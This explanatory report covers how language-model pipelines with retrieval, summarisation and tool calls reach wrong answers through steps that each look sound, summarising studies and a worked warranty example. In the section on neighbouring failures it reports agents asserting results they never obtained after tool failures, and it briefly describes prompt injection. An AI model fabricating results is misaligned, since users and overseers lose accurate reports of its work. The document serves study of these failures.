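# Tool-embedded reasoning risk: how a language-model system reaches a wrong answer through steps that each look correct

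## The pipeline and the kind of failure meant

Tool-embedded reasoning risk is the risk that a system with a language model at its core gives a wrong answer, or takes a wrong action, through steps that each look correct. Such a system searches a collection of documents, shortens what it finds, reasons over the shortened version, sends requests to other software and then replies. Any of these steps can work correctly on the material it receives even though that material lacks the fact needed to settle the question, so the failure can occur without an attacker or a broken component.

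The phrase "tool-embedded reasoning risk" appears to have no standard definition in the research literature. Researchers study parts of the problem under names such as silent failure, cascading hallucination and the local-global gap. Megagon's *Does Using Tools Make AI Less Reliable at Reasoning* comes closest in wording. It describes a study from ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, in which access to tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 points, but models without tools won up to 41.5% more often in side-by-side comparisons of the reasoning. That study concerns right answers with weak justifications, whereas this report covers wrong answers reached through steps that each look correct.

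### The parts of the system

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise and write code. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the models of the AI company Anthropic, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The context window is the amount of text that the model can refer to while it generates more, and Anthropic compares it to a working memory. Information that the model did not learn in training can affect the output only if it is in that window.

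A tool call is a structured request that names a function and gives values for its parameters. The model writes the call, and other software carries it out. Lambert's textbook chapter *Tool Use and Function Calling* describes the process. The developer puts each tool's name, purpose and parameters in the context window. When the model's output contains a call, such as a film search for "Star Wars", the surrounding program runs the search and appends the result to the text so far. The model then continues from there, and the loop repeats until the model produces an output without a call, which the program returns as the answer. The model has no direct access to the film database, so if the returned text leaves something out, nothing else in the loop supplies it. Lambert's sample instructions to the model include a warning not to make assumptions about what values to plug into functions.

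People usually call a system that runs such a loop an agent, although *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes that the term has no standard definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent fairly narrowly, as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through several uncertain steps, and interacts with its environment with little or no human oversight. The failure described here can happen in much simpler systems, even one that runs a single search and then writes a single summary. Low oversight makes it worse because nobody is reading what passes between the steps.

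### One request, stage by stage

A pipeline is a sequence of stages in which each stage works on what earlier ones pass on. A handoff is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Authors divide the sequence differently. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, counts five stages: query formulation, retrieval, intermediate reasoning, tool use and final synthesis. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, a position paper from Google, sort failures under planning, retrieval, reasoning and action. Neither scheme has a separate stage for shortening documents, but it deserves one because text is lost there.

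In an invented example, a maintenance clerk asks a company's assistant, "Is the coolant pump in hall 3 still under warranty? If it is, book the repair."

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The clerk's request | The search phrase "coolant pump warranty period" |
| Retrieval | The search phrase and the company's documents | Five passages, with the supplier's warranty terms at the top |
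| Shortening | The five passages, about four pages | "Coolant pumps carry a 24-month warranty from purchase." |
| Reasoning | The request and the summary | A plan to find out when the company bought this pump |
| Tool call | The plan and the description of the inventory tool | A lookup of the coolant pump in hall 3 |
| Tool result | The lookup | "Bought 11 months ago. Installer: outside contractor." |
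| Answer and action | The request, the summary and the inventory record | A repair booked under warranty, and a message that the pump is covered |

The retrieval stage uses retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system fetches text from an outside collection and puts it into the context window next to the question, so that the model need not rely on what it learned in training. Most such systems choose the text using embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a separate model computes from passages so that similar content gets similar lists. The system computes one list q for the search phrase and compares it with the list d of every stored passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), which reaches 1 when the two point the same way. It then passes on the few passages with the highest scores. The score measures how similar two texts are, not whether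 the passage answers the question. Traditional RAG also strips away context when it encodes the stored text, before any search takes place, and as a result often misses the relevant information, as Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* explains.

*Context engineering*, a guide for developers by Isabella He (2026), describes how tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages pile up until the agent hits its token limit or the developer is paying for text that no longer helps. The remedy is compression, which means replacing a text or data set with a shorter version, such as a summary, an extract, or a tool result cut off after a certain number of lines. Agents on long tasks also compress their own working record, which developers call compaction. In Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compaction starts by default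 when the record fills 90% of the context window.

The reasoning stage therefore receives only part of what was already a selection. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, uses "context assembly" for the process that decides what enters the window, in what order and with what priority, and treats it as a separate source of failure. (Bousetouane works partly for ProofAgent.ai, and the paper tests that company's tool for scoring contexts, so its support for measuring them has a commercial side.) At the reasoning stage, the model has the request and a one-line summary, but not the four pages or any sign that something in them mattered.

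### Where the answer goes wrong

The pump is not under warranty. The supplier's warranty lasts 24 months, but only six if an outside contractor installed the pump, and the summary left out that exception. The system processed both the exception and the fact that a contractor installed the pump, but the two were never in the context window at the same time.

In this kind of failure, the final answer or action is wrong, yet a reviewer who sees the input and output of any single stage finds nothing to object to. Each output is correct given the stage's input, even if that input was incomplete. The search phrase suits the question, the top passage comes from the right document, the inventory record is accurate, and 11 months is less than 24.

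The summary is the stage whose correctness one might dispute, because its reviewer has the full terms and could notice that the exception is missing. But a one-line summary of four pages has to omit nearly everything, and the exception matters only for pumps that a contractor installed, a fact that enters the pipeline three stages later. A reviewer who required a summary to keep every exception to a rule it reports would catch the fault. So whether a stage "looks correct" depends partly on the standard it has to meet, and most summarisers work to a loose one.

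Other papers describe similar failures. Sinha and colleagues write that a small retrieval error at the start of a ten-turn task can make the final result entirely irrelevant even if every step appears logical in isolation. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) formally defines reasoning traces (the written records of a system's steps) in which every step has support but the whole fails to settle the question. Mishra calls the pattern "local coherence under global falsity", but his definition of a cascading hallucination is narrower than the failure meant here. It requires some stage to produce a factual error that later stages preserve or enlarge. In the pump case, the general rule is in the terms and the record is correct, so nothing before the conclusion is invented. Mishra also offers a proof that checks on single steps miss such cascades, but it follows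 almost immediately from his definition, which stipulates that later outputs agree with what they received. The proof explains why these checks miss cascades but doesn't show how often this happens.

The fact that a run finishes normally is poor evidence that its answer is right. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) tested several ways of turning plain-language questions about program code into results from Joern, a code-analysis tool. In the version with an agent loop, the three models with usable data returned an answer in 88 to 100% of trials, but the answer matched the verified result in only 15 to 25%. The test had only 20 tasks and used older open-weight models. Its figures also do not separate runs with a visible blunder from runs in which each step would have passed review.

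### Neighbouring failures

A fabricated fact is a statement that nothing in the model's input supports. A reviewer can find it, at least in principle, by comparing a single step's output with its input. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that when tools failed during a task, 6 to 26% of the affected runs ended with the agent asserting a specific result it had never obtained. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt.

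The boundary is less clear than those definitions suggest. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* traces the fabrications to the moment when the agent first accepts faulty data without detecting a problem. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* finds that the fabrication rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool's response signals the failure, and that the agent reports the failure honestly when it does. Some of what these papers count as fabrication may therefore be closer to reasonable use of bad input.

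Unlike a crashed tool, the failures that matter here produce no error message or timeout. An API, the interface through which one program requests data from another, can return a well-formed response with a success code and the wrong number. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls this a silent API failure. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines silent failure more broadly: the call appears to succeed, but the returned information is not sufficient for the task, and nobody downstream learns of the limitation. Its example is an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records".

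Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 such failures among 15 biological data sources that an agent reached through a platform called ToolUniverse. They placed 52 of them in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the layer of code that presents the API to the agent. They looked specifically for suspected faults and call their cases illustrative, so the count doesn't estimate how common such failures are. It does suggest that much of the trouble arises before the model does any reasoning.

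*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a case that readers can check line by line. The researchers queried a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies of 51 to 200 employees. The service returned 28,417 records when they wrote the seniority as "vp" and zero when they wrote "vice_president", and it reported success both times. When they wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of the comma the service expected, they got 160,884 records, exactly as many as with no size limit, so the service had ignored the range. Several of the researchers work for Monid, whose paid service carried the queries, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.

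Li and colleagues then let agents work with such responses. In 41% of cases the agents told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they made up a figure. Only the denials fit the kind of failure meant here, since "none found" is a fair reading of a successful search that returned zero results.

In an attack, somebody plants text for the system to find. The usual form is prompt injection, in which a web page or a tool's output contains instructions meant to override those of the developer or the user. According to Bousetouane, the underlying weakness is that trusted instructions and untrusted data often sit in the same context window. An attacker can exploit the same handoffs that fail by accident, and some defences may work against both attacks and accidents. But in the pump case, every document was written in good faith and nobody wants the clerk to get a wrong answer, so screening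 the input for hostile text would find nothing.

### Three faults that produce it

Compression can drop the information that decides the answer, as happened with the six-month rule. This information is typically a qualifier, such as a condition, date, exception or hedge, that limits what a statement supports.

Retrieval can return a distractor, a document that resembles the question but does not contain the answer. The warranty terms for another manufacturer's coolant pump would closely match the clerk's search phrase, and a model could summarise and apply them correctly and still give the wrong answer.

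A model can turn an unclear request or finding into a definite action. If hall 3 has two coolant pumps, the booking tool still requires one inventory number, and the model can enter the first one the lookup returns. The evaluation instructions in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describe the same problem with an address book, where an agent finds several contacts who match the recipient's name and assumes, without asking, that one is right. They also warn of agents that set the maximum number of search results to one and then treat the only result as correct.

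## How sound steps can end in a wrong answer

A reviewer who says that each step of a run looks correct has not said what the steps were compared with or whether together they answer the question. Chu and colleagues formally define these as separate issues. In their setting, a model receives a question and a set of passages, writes numbered reasoning steps and submits an answer. The questions are "multi-hop", meaning the answer depends on facts from several passages. The model does not search or call tools, so any failure lies in its reasoning.

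### Local soundness and global sufficiency

Let q be the question, D the passages, r the trace and a the submitted answer. A step of the trace is substantive if removing it would remove a fact, an inference, a calculation or something similar. Headings, plans and restatements of the question don't count. A substantive step is sound if the passages and the preceding steps support it. Let ℓ be 1 for a sound step and 0 for an unsound one. Local soundness is the product over the n substantive steps:

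L = ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₙ

A single unsupported step therefore makes L zero.

Alignment, A, is 1 if the trace pursues what the question asked for, with the same entity, relation, conditions and type of answer. Closure, C, is 1 if the claims in the trace, taken as true, establish the submitted answer. The rule for closure is strict, because a fact that appears in the passages but not in the trace cannot fill a hole in the argument. Global sufficiency requires both:

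G = A × C

The local-global gap is the case where L = 1 and G = 0.

Chu and colleagues illustrate it with a question about which film's director was born first, "Please Give" or "Moonstruck". According to the passages, Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, directed "Please Give", and Norman Jewison, born in 1926, directed "Moonstruck". Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote down all four facts with the right passage numbers and concluded that Jewison was born before Holofcener, but then submitted "Please Give". Every step has support and the trace addresses the question, so L = 1 and A = 1, but the trace supports "Moonstruck" instead of the submitted answer, so C = 0.

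In answer decoupling, the model submits a wrong answer even though the trace already establishes the right one, so more evidence would not have helped. *TrAC* (2026) describes how to expose this mismatch by appending a cue for the final answer to the finished trace and letting the model answer again. In its made-up example, the trace reaches x − 2 = 8 and the model returns 8. When asked again after the full trace, the model returns 10.

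Path deviation is the case where A = 0. Suppose a question asks for the country where a novel's author was born, and the passages give her birthplace as Paris, France. A trace could correctly identify the author and her birthplace, then conclude that the requested city is Paris. Everything in the trace about the author is true, but the question asked for a country.

In incomplete reasoning, the trace stays on the right target but stops before it establishes the right answer, as the film trace would have done without Holofcener's year of birth. Chu and colleagues classify each case by the first link that fails, so a trace that fails both alignment and closure counts as path deviation.

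### How often it happens

Chu and colleagues drew 1,300 questions from three public benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Each question comes with useful passages mixed among distractors. A typical MuSiQue question has about 20 passages, of which three matter. Two people screened the questions and kept the 866 for which the passages supported exactly one answer and that answer matched the benchmark's. Three language models, Qwen3-8B, the larger Qwen3-32B and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, each answered all 866.

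Two annotators independently read each of the 2,598 responses. They judged the steps and the alignment before seeing the submitted answer, and a third annotator settled disagreements. The models answered 81.4% of the questions correctly. In 79.3% of responses the trace was locally sound, in 88.0% it was globally sufficient, and in 73.7% it was both.

Of the 313 globally insufficient responses, 145 (46.3%) were locally sound. These gap cases consisted of 69 answer decouplings, 51 path deviations and 25 cases of incomplete reasoning. They made up only 5.6% of all responses but accounted for 132 of the 484 wrong answers. The remaining wrong answers involved at least one unsupported step. Even a perfect check of every step against the evidence would therefore have missed 27% of the errors in this study.

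Some of these failures are easy to spot. Anyone who reads the film trace to the end will notice that its last line contradicts the rest. Path deviation is harder to spot, particularly for a reader who has forgotten the exact wording of the question.

### What automatic checks catch

The researchers then tested five automatic checkers on the same responses. RAGAS and VeriScore split a response into claims and report the share that the evidence supports. AlignScore rates how well the passages support each substantive step. The alignment judge is a language model given only the question and the trace. The closure judge is an older model trained to decide whether one text implies another. It is given the trace, the question and the answer, but not the evidence. The researchers set each checker's alarm threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable responses, meaning those that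 were both sound and sufficient. The table shows the percentage of failures each checker caught at that threshold.

| Checker | What it compares | All gap cases (145) | Path deviation (51) | Incomplete reasoning (25) | Answer decoupling (69) | Unsound traces (539) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | Evidence with trace and answer | 11.0 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 8.7 | 40.8 |
| VeriScore | Evidence with trace and answer | 9.7 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 39.5 |
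| AlignScore | Evidence with trace | 6.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Alignment judge | Question with trace | 42.1 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 17.4 | 51.8 |
| Closure judge | Trace with answer | 42.8 | 13.7 | 64.0 | 56.5 | 13.7 |

The evidence checkers do badly on gap cases because the link they test is intact. RAGAS and VeriScore also receive the submitted answer, but they report the proportion of claims that are supported. Even if they mark "Please Give" as unsupported, one bad claim among six still leaves a score of 83%.

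The two judges do much better on the failures they target, but each still misses more than half of the gap cases overall. False alarms are also a problem, since at this setting the closure judge flags up to 95 reliable responses along with about 62 gap cases and 74 unsound traces.

A stronger model narrows the difference considerably. To grade their later experiments, Chu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same written guidelines as the human annotators. On the original responses, it found 126 of the 145 gap cases (87%) and wrongly labelled 11 other responses as gap cases. For some judgements it also had the reference answers, which a checker in a working system would not have, so 87% is probably too optimistic for practice. Still, the low figures in the table are partly due to the researchers' choice of checkers, and automatic checking can do better.

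### Training a model to avoid the gap

As a remedy, Chu and colleagues propose E-Closure, which trains the model further on pairs of examples that differ in one respect. If the passage places the author's birth in Berlin instead of Paris, the first step that depends on that passage must change. If the question asks for the city instead of the country, the whole trace must change. If the trace changes, the answer must change too.

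The training goal expresses this as preferences. Take two inputs, u and u′, with their proper outputs, z and z′, and let S(z | u) be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to z after u. Training computes two margins:

Δ = S(z | u) − S(z′ | u)

Δ′ = S(z′ | u′) − S(z | u′)

Both margins should reach 0.5. A model that favours the same output whatever the input can reach this target on one margin but never on both. Each margin Δ adds a penalty of h(0.5 − Δ), where h(t) = 0.1 × log(1 + exp(t / 0.1)). The penalty is close to zero when the margin is well above the target and grows almost in proportion to the shortfall when the margin is below it. Three kinds of change with two margins each give six penalties, and training adds their average to the ordinary loss for writing correct responses.

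After E-Closure, accuracy averaged over the three models and three benchmarks rose from 79.8% to 92.8%, and the share of responses that were both sound and sufficient rose from about 70% to 89.0%. But the gap rate went from 5.4% in the untrained models to 6.2%. Ordinary training on correct examples also improved accuracy and the soundness of the steps, but it raised the gap rate to between 10.4% and 10.7%.

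On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three benchmarks, gap rates rose from 6 to 11% before E-Closure training to 12 to 19% after it. This is partly because only sound traces can count toward the gap rate, and the untrained models wrote fully sound traces for only 30 to 58% of the MuSiQue questions. Among sound traces, the gap rate went from 25 to 22% for Qwen3-8B, from 10 to 13% for Qwen3-32B and from 18 to 21% for Ministral. Training made sound steps far more common, but a sound trace was about as likely as before to miss the question or the answer.

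GPT-5.6 Sol built the training examples and graded the results. Human auditors who checked 360 responses mostly agreed with its grades, but it had missed 14 of the 35 traces they judged unsound. In the audit, E-Closure produced a clearly higher share of reliable responses than training on the same examples without preferences. Its lead over a simpler method that also uses preferences was within the margin of error.

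Tying the answer more tightly to the trace also carries a risk. E-Closure rewards a model for following an altered trace even when the passages it was given contradict it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of a distractor and left the full evidence in place. Across four sizes of Qwen3, 40 to 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, and in 28 to 42% of the edited cases the model answered with the inserted title. Replacing the trace with one written from the right evidence repaired more failures than placing better evidence beside the old trace. A model in a pipeline may therefore repeat a mistaken conclusion from an earlier stage even when it also has the documents that refute it.

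### Sound relative to its input

Chu and colleagues tested models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer. Larger models may show the gap less often. The untrained Qwen3-32B had a lower gap rate than Qwen3-8B on all three benchmarks, in one case 0.4% compared with 5.0%.

A more serious limit for pipelines is that the models always had sufficient evidence. The screeners rejected 434 questions, 230 of them mainly because the passages lacked a necessary fact or a link between facts. Rejecting those questions was right for a study of reasoning, but it excluded cases where evidence is missing, as it is after a bad search or a careless summary.

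With sufficient evidence, L, A and C together guarantee a correct answer. If the passages support only one answer, and sound steps from those passages establish an answer to the question, it must be that one. The guarantee no longer holds when a stage receives a shortened or mistaken version (D′) of the full source (D). A trace can then be locally sound and globally sufficient when measured against D′, and so sound relative to its input, while its answer is wrong according to D.

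In the coolant pump example from the previous section, L, A and C all equal 1 when measured against the summary and the inventory record, but the answer is wrong when checked against the supplier's full terms, which include the six-month exception.

No check confined to the reasoning step can detect this, however capable the checker is. Suppose two suppliers have identical inventory records, but only one has the six-month exception. A summariser that drops exceptions produces the same sentence for both. A checker given only the request, the summary, the record, the trace and the answer therefore receives the same text in both cases, even though the answer is right for one supplier and wrong for the other.

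A checker might refuse to approve an answer about a warranty without seeing the full terms, because warranties usually have exceptions. But it would have to refuse whether the answer was right or wrong, since only text from outside the step could show which it was. A check placed between stages can do better if it has access to the original document.

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) shows how much the verdict on a step depends on which premises the checker receives. The researchers tested whether claims in human-written proofs followed from the premises cited for them, and 230 claims failed. Most of those verdicts changed when the checker had all the original premises of the problem. For example, one step drew a conclusion about a German politician, Heinrich Schmidt, but cited only the premise about his memberships. The premise that he was German and a politician was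 elsewhere in the problem.

In those proofs, too little text made valid claims look unsupported. In strict deduction, missing text can cause only this kind of error, because an additional premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows. Warranty terms, laws and medical advice contain general rules with exceptions, so additional text can overturn a conclusion. A checker with too little of that text may therefore also approve a false claim.

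*PageRecall* (2026) describes a small test of this kind of check in a system that answers questions about research papers. The researchers added a gate, a check that can hold back an output before the next stage uses it. The gate compared each part of an answer only with the text of the pages cited for that part. In development, 39 of 67 parts passed. The researchers report that whether a part passed was nearly independent of whether the answer was right.

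Enforcing the gate cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 90.2 to 53.7%, partly because the scoring treated a blank as a wrong answer. These percentages appear to refer to the same 41 questions as the gate's pass rate. If so, 3 of the 25 supported answers were wrong, compared with 1 of the 16 unsupported ones. These counts are too small to establish a difference in error rates. They mainly show that the gate rejected correct answers with poor citations, which is a different problem from approving wrong answers with good ones.

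*TRACE* (2026), which scores how well a model's argument is constructed, includes this failure among its false positives, which are arguments that score highly although the answer is wrong. Such an argument can reason validly from a false premise or rely on outdated information. The model can also reason correctly about a problem it has misread, which corresponds to path deviation, or reason correctly and then select the wrong option, which corresponds to answer decoupling.

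### When a tool replaces the reasoning

Tools can make a model's answers more accurate while leaving less reasoning to check. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes one form of this, called tool-induced myopia, in which access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. The study, which is the source of the Megagon figures in the previous section, deliberately excluded faulty tools. Its only tool was a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, and its definition of myopia assumes that the model calls the interpreter correctly and the code runs without error.

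One problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through one case by hand and found the set from 6 to 11. It then had a program try all 15 ways of forming the pairs, for every starting number up to a limit. The program also found the sets from 1 to 6 and from 2 to 7, and the model treated the search as strong evidence that there were no others. The list is correct, but a search up to a limit cannot rule out solutions beyond it, and the model never proved that there are none.

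Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems for which code helps but is not enough, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them with and without a code interpreter. They used GPT-5 to choose which of the two versions of each solution had fewer reasoning errors, but only where the final answers were correct.

| Model | Accuracy without tool (%) | Accuracy with tool (%) | Comparisons won by the tool version (%) |
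|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

On average, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the tool, while the judge preferred the tool versions' reasoning in 47.6% of comparisons. The often-quoted gain of 19.3 points comes from o4-mini alone, and the judge slightly preferred that model's reasoning with the tool. The finding that models without tools won up to 41.5% more often matches the result for GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell with the tool. The two models that gained the most accuracy are also the only two whose tool-assisted reasoning the judge preferred, so the table does not show a simple trade-off between accuracy and reasoning quality.

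Other measurements support the researchers' claim more consistently. All seven models left out more of the reference solutions' steps with the tool (48.8% on average) than without it (46.2%), but a valid solution that takes another route can also score badly on this measure. Arithmetic errors became rarer, while errors of logic and unjustified assumptions became more common in nearly all cases. The researchers also read ten solutions per model that their metrics had marked as especially suspect, and found myopia in 54.3% of them. Because they picked the worst-looking cases, that percentage is weak evidence of how common myopia is in general.

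The reasoning also looked worse in solutions with more tool calls. Harder problems probably require more calls, which could explain part of the pattern, although each solution was compared with the same model's solution to the same problem without the tool.

The researchers also tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an added sentence telling the model to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to the model's ordinary tool-assisted ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second was further training on pairs of better and worse solutions. With this training, accuracy was 27.6%, and the judge preferred the new solutions in 58.2% of comparisons.

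Other studies give strong evidence for using tools. In *MathConstraint* (2026), a set of 329 combinatorial problems whose answers a program can verify, access to Python raised the accuracy of Claude 4.6 Sonnet from 18.5% to 70.5%. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on long chains of dependent steps. When the researchers disabled code execution after step 31 but left the earlier work in view, accuracy on the next step was between 0 and 0.4%, no better than guessing among 220 options, and extra attempts didn't help. The models depended completely on the tool, but removing it would only have made their answers worse.

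These studies give no reason to think that tools generally make answers less accurate. The myopia study examined reasoning only where the answers were right, so it cannot show that tools cause wrong answers. It does give a reason to worry about review, because a reader of the trace has less to examine when a tool's output replaces an argument.

How much this matters depends on the tool. A code interpreter returns exactly what the code computes, so a model is often right to rely on it. Relying on a search engine or summariser is riskier, because it can return something accurate but incomplete. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model trusted a tool's signal too much and discounted what it already knew. In the pump case, what the model already knew might have been the only reason to check the warranty terms again.

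## Summaries and partial tool results that drop what decides the answer

The summary in the coolant pump example left out a qualifier, the six-month limit for pumps that a contractor installed. Summaries lose qualifiers easily because they have room for little beyond the main claims, and because most sentences still read well without their conditions.

Here is an invented passage from a manufacturer's quarterly report:

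> Revenue rose 20% to $240 million, which includes $32 million from a single order that the customer does not plan to repeat. Operating margin widened from 11% to 14%, mainly because the company postponed plant maintenance until next quarter. The company expects to renew its largest contract, at a lower price.

A summary of less than half the length might look like this:

> Revenue rose 20% to $240 million. Operating margin widened from 11% to 14%. The company expects to renew its largest contract.

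All three sentences in the summary are true, so they would pass a fact-check against the report. But someone who reads only the summary would think the company is growing fast and becoming more profitable. Without the single order, revenue would have been $208 million, up only 4% from $200 million a year earlier. The maintenance bill will arrive next quarter, and the renewed contract will bring in less money. An investor who might reasonably buy the shares based on the summary might decide not to after reading the passage.

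### Investment decisions from full documents and from summaries

In a 2026 experiment, researchers measured how often compression changes a decision of this kind. They took documents for the first three quarters of 2025 from members of the S&P 100, an index of about 100 of the largest American companies. The documents were the sections of quarterly reports in which managers discuss the results, and the parts of earnings calls in which those managers answer analysts' questions. Versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek compressed each document into exactly 20 bullet points.

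Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then read either the full document or the 20 points. It estimated the probability that the share would lose more than 5% over the next quarter, gain more than 5%, or end up in between. The most probable outcome counted as its decision, roughly equivalent to sell, buy or hold. Its instructions were to use only the text and to ignore the share price and anything else it knew about the company.

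A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the researchers also ran the decision model again on the full documents. The decision changed in about 11% of the managers' discussions and 9% of the calls, compared with roughly a quarter to a third of cases when the 20 points replaced the full document. Random variation therefore explains less than half of the changes seen with the 20 points. Some of those changes were probably small, since a move from "hold" to "buy" counts as much as a move from "sell" to "buy".

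Longer summaries reduced the problem but did not remove it. On a subset of 150 documents, the researchers varied the summary limit from 5 to 40 points. The estimated probabilities came closer to those from the full text, especially between 20 and 40 points, but the decision still changed much more often than it did across repeated runs.

The researchers describe two patterns behind the changes. In the first, decontextualization, a summary keeps an important fact but separates it from the caveat or comparison needed to interpret it. To study this, they split documents into single facts and labelled each one as headline, context or boilerplate. A headline fact, such as a rise in revenue, could change the decision on its own. Without a context fact, the decision model would interpret a headline fact differently. In the invented report, the single order is a context fact.

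The basic instruction to the summarisers probably encouraged them to present facts without their context. It asked for the 20 most material facts and forbade combining facts in a bullet. A summariser that follows it has to separate a figure from its caveat, and the caveat then has to rank among the 20 by itself, although it looks minor on its own.

The other pattern is model dependency: different summarisers keep different parts of the same source. In a comparison of four summarisers on 597 documents, two summaries of the same document led to the same decision only 75% of the time on average. Part of that disagreement must come from the decision model's own variation. Even so, replacing one summariser with another may change many decisions, even if the decision model stays the same.

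### Comparing several summaries with the source

The researchers' remedy, Agentic Context Compression, uses this disagreement to find what to check. Two models each write a 20-point summary, following fuller instructions to keep any comparison needed to interpret a number and any caveat that changes the interpretation. An agent then looks for points where the summaries differ. It searches the source for the disputed terms and reads short passages around them, making at least four such checks per document, rather than reading the whole source.

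The agent records whether the source supports each claim it checks, leaves the claim unclear, or shows that the claim goes too far. It also records whether each summary covers the important passages. It then selects the summary with the lower risk of overclaiming or, if the two risks are about equal, the one with broader coverage.

In one case, managers at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said on an earnings call that they could not yet quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, and could not rule out further charges on older programmes. One summary of the call listed Golden Dome among the main new sources of growth and omitted the warning about older programmes. The agent selected the other summary, which kept both qualifications. The decision model chose "neutral" after reading either the full call or the selected summary, but chose the optimistic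 outcome after reading the rejected summary.

At the same length, the method preserved decisions made from the full text better than single summaries did. But in a check that used five classes of return instead of three, the decision still changed in 21 to 23% of cases. A decision is more likely to change when there are more classes, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

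The method also cannot restore information that both summaries omit. If both summarisers reduced the supplier's terms to a 24-month warranty, their summaries would agree, and the agent would have no reason to look for the six-month exception.

### Telling the summariser what the summary is for

A summariser can choose better what to keep if it knows how the reader will use the summary. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GACC-Bench* with 281 documents and records of agents' work. They wrote 500 goals, each a broad description of what a reader wants to do with the text, and attached 4 to 12 questions to each. The summariser received the source, the goal and a length limit, but not the questions. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then answered the questions from the summary alone.

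In one part of the study, each source had two goals, so the researchers could give the summariser the right goal, the other goal or none. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the summary was limited to 10% of the source's length.

| Summariser | No goal | Other goal | Right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.2 | 20.1 | 57.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.7 | 19.5 | 42.6 |
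| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13.4 | 10.6 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.4 | 18.1 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.7 | 18.6 | 47.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26.4 | 22.6 | 50.7 |

The right goal helped every model considerably, but the wrong goal gave worse results than no goal. This matters for pipelines that rewrite the user's request at the start. The clerk wanted to know whether a particular pump was covered, but the search phrase was "coolant pump warranty period". A summariser given this phrase as its goal would report the number of months and treat the rule about installers as secondary.

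Even with the right goal, the summaries often left out information needed to answer the questions. On the full set of 500 goals, the best summariser, GPT-6 Astra, preserved enough to answer 57.4% of the questions at the 10% limit. It preserved enough to answer every question attached to a goal for only 14.8% of goals, compared with 96.8% when the reader had the full source. A summary is therefore much more likely to lack what is needed for a decision that depends on several facts than for a single lookup.

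The contrast with the full source comes partly from how Liu and colleagues built the test. They kept only questions that models could answer reliably from the full text and removed those that models could answer without it. They also set severe length limits, and questions that ask for several details at once are hard to answer from any short text. The study is better evidence of how much a stated goal matters than of how much an ordinary summary loses.

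A generic summary can lose the decisive fact even when the source is short. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) inserted an invented but realistic risk, such as a settlement payment, into the filings of twelve American companies and asked a model how likely it was to sell the company's shares. They measured the risk's influence by comparing that answer with the average answer when neutral text of the same length replaced the risk. In a 2,000-token filing, the risk raised the probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points.

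In a second arrangement, the model first took notes on each part of the filing and then decided from the notes alone. The influence of the risk fell to effectively zero (−0.1 points). This happened even at 2,000 tokens, where the whole filing fitted into a single part. Liu and Liu ran two versions of the surrounding text for each company and found no mention of the risk in the notes from any of the 24 filings.

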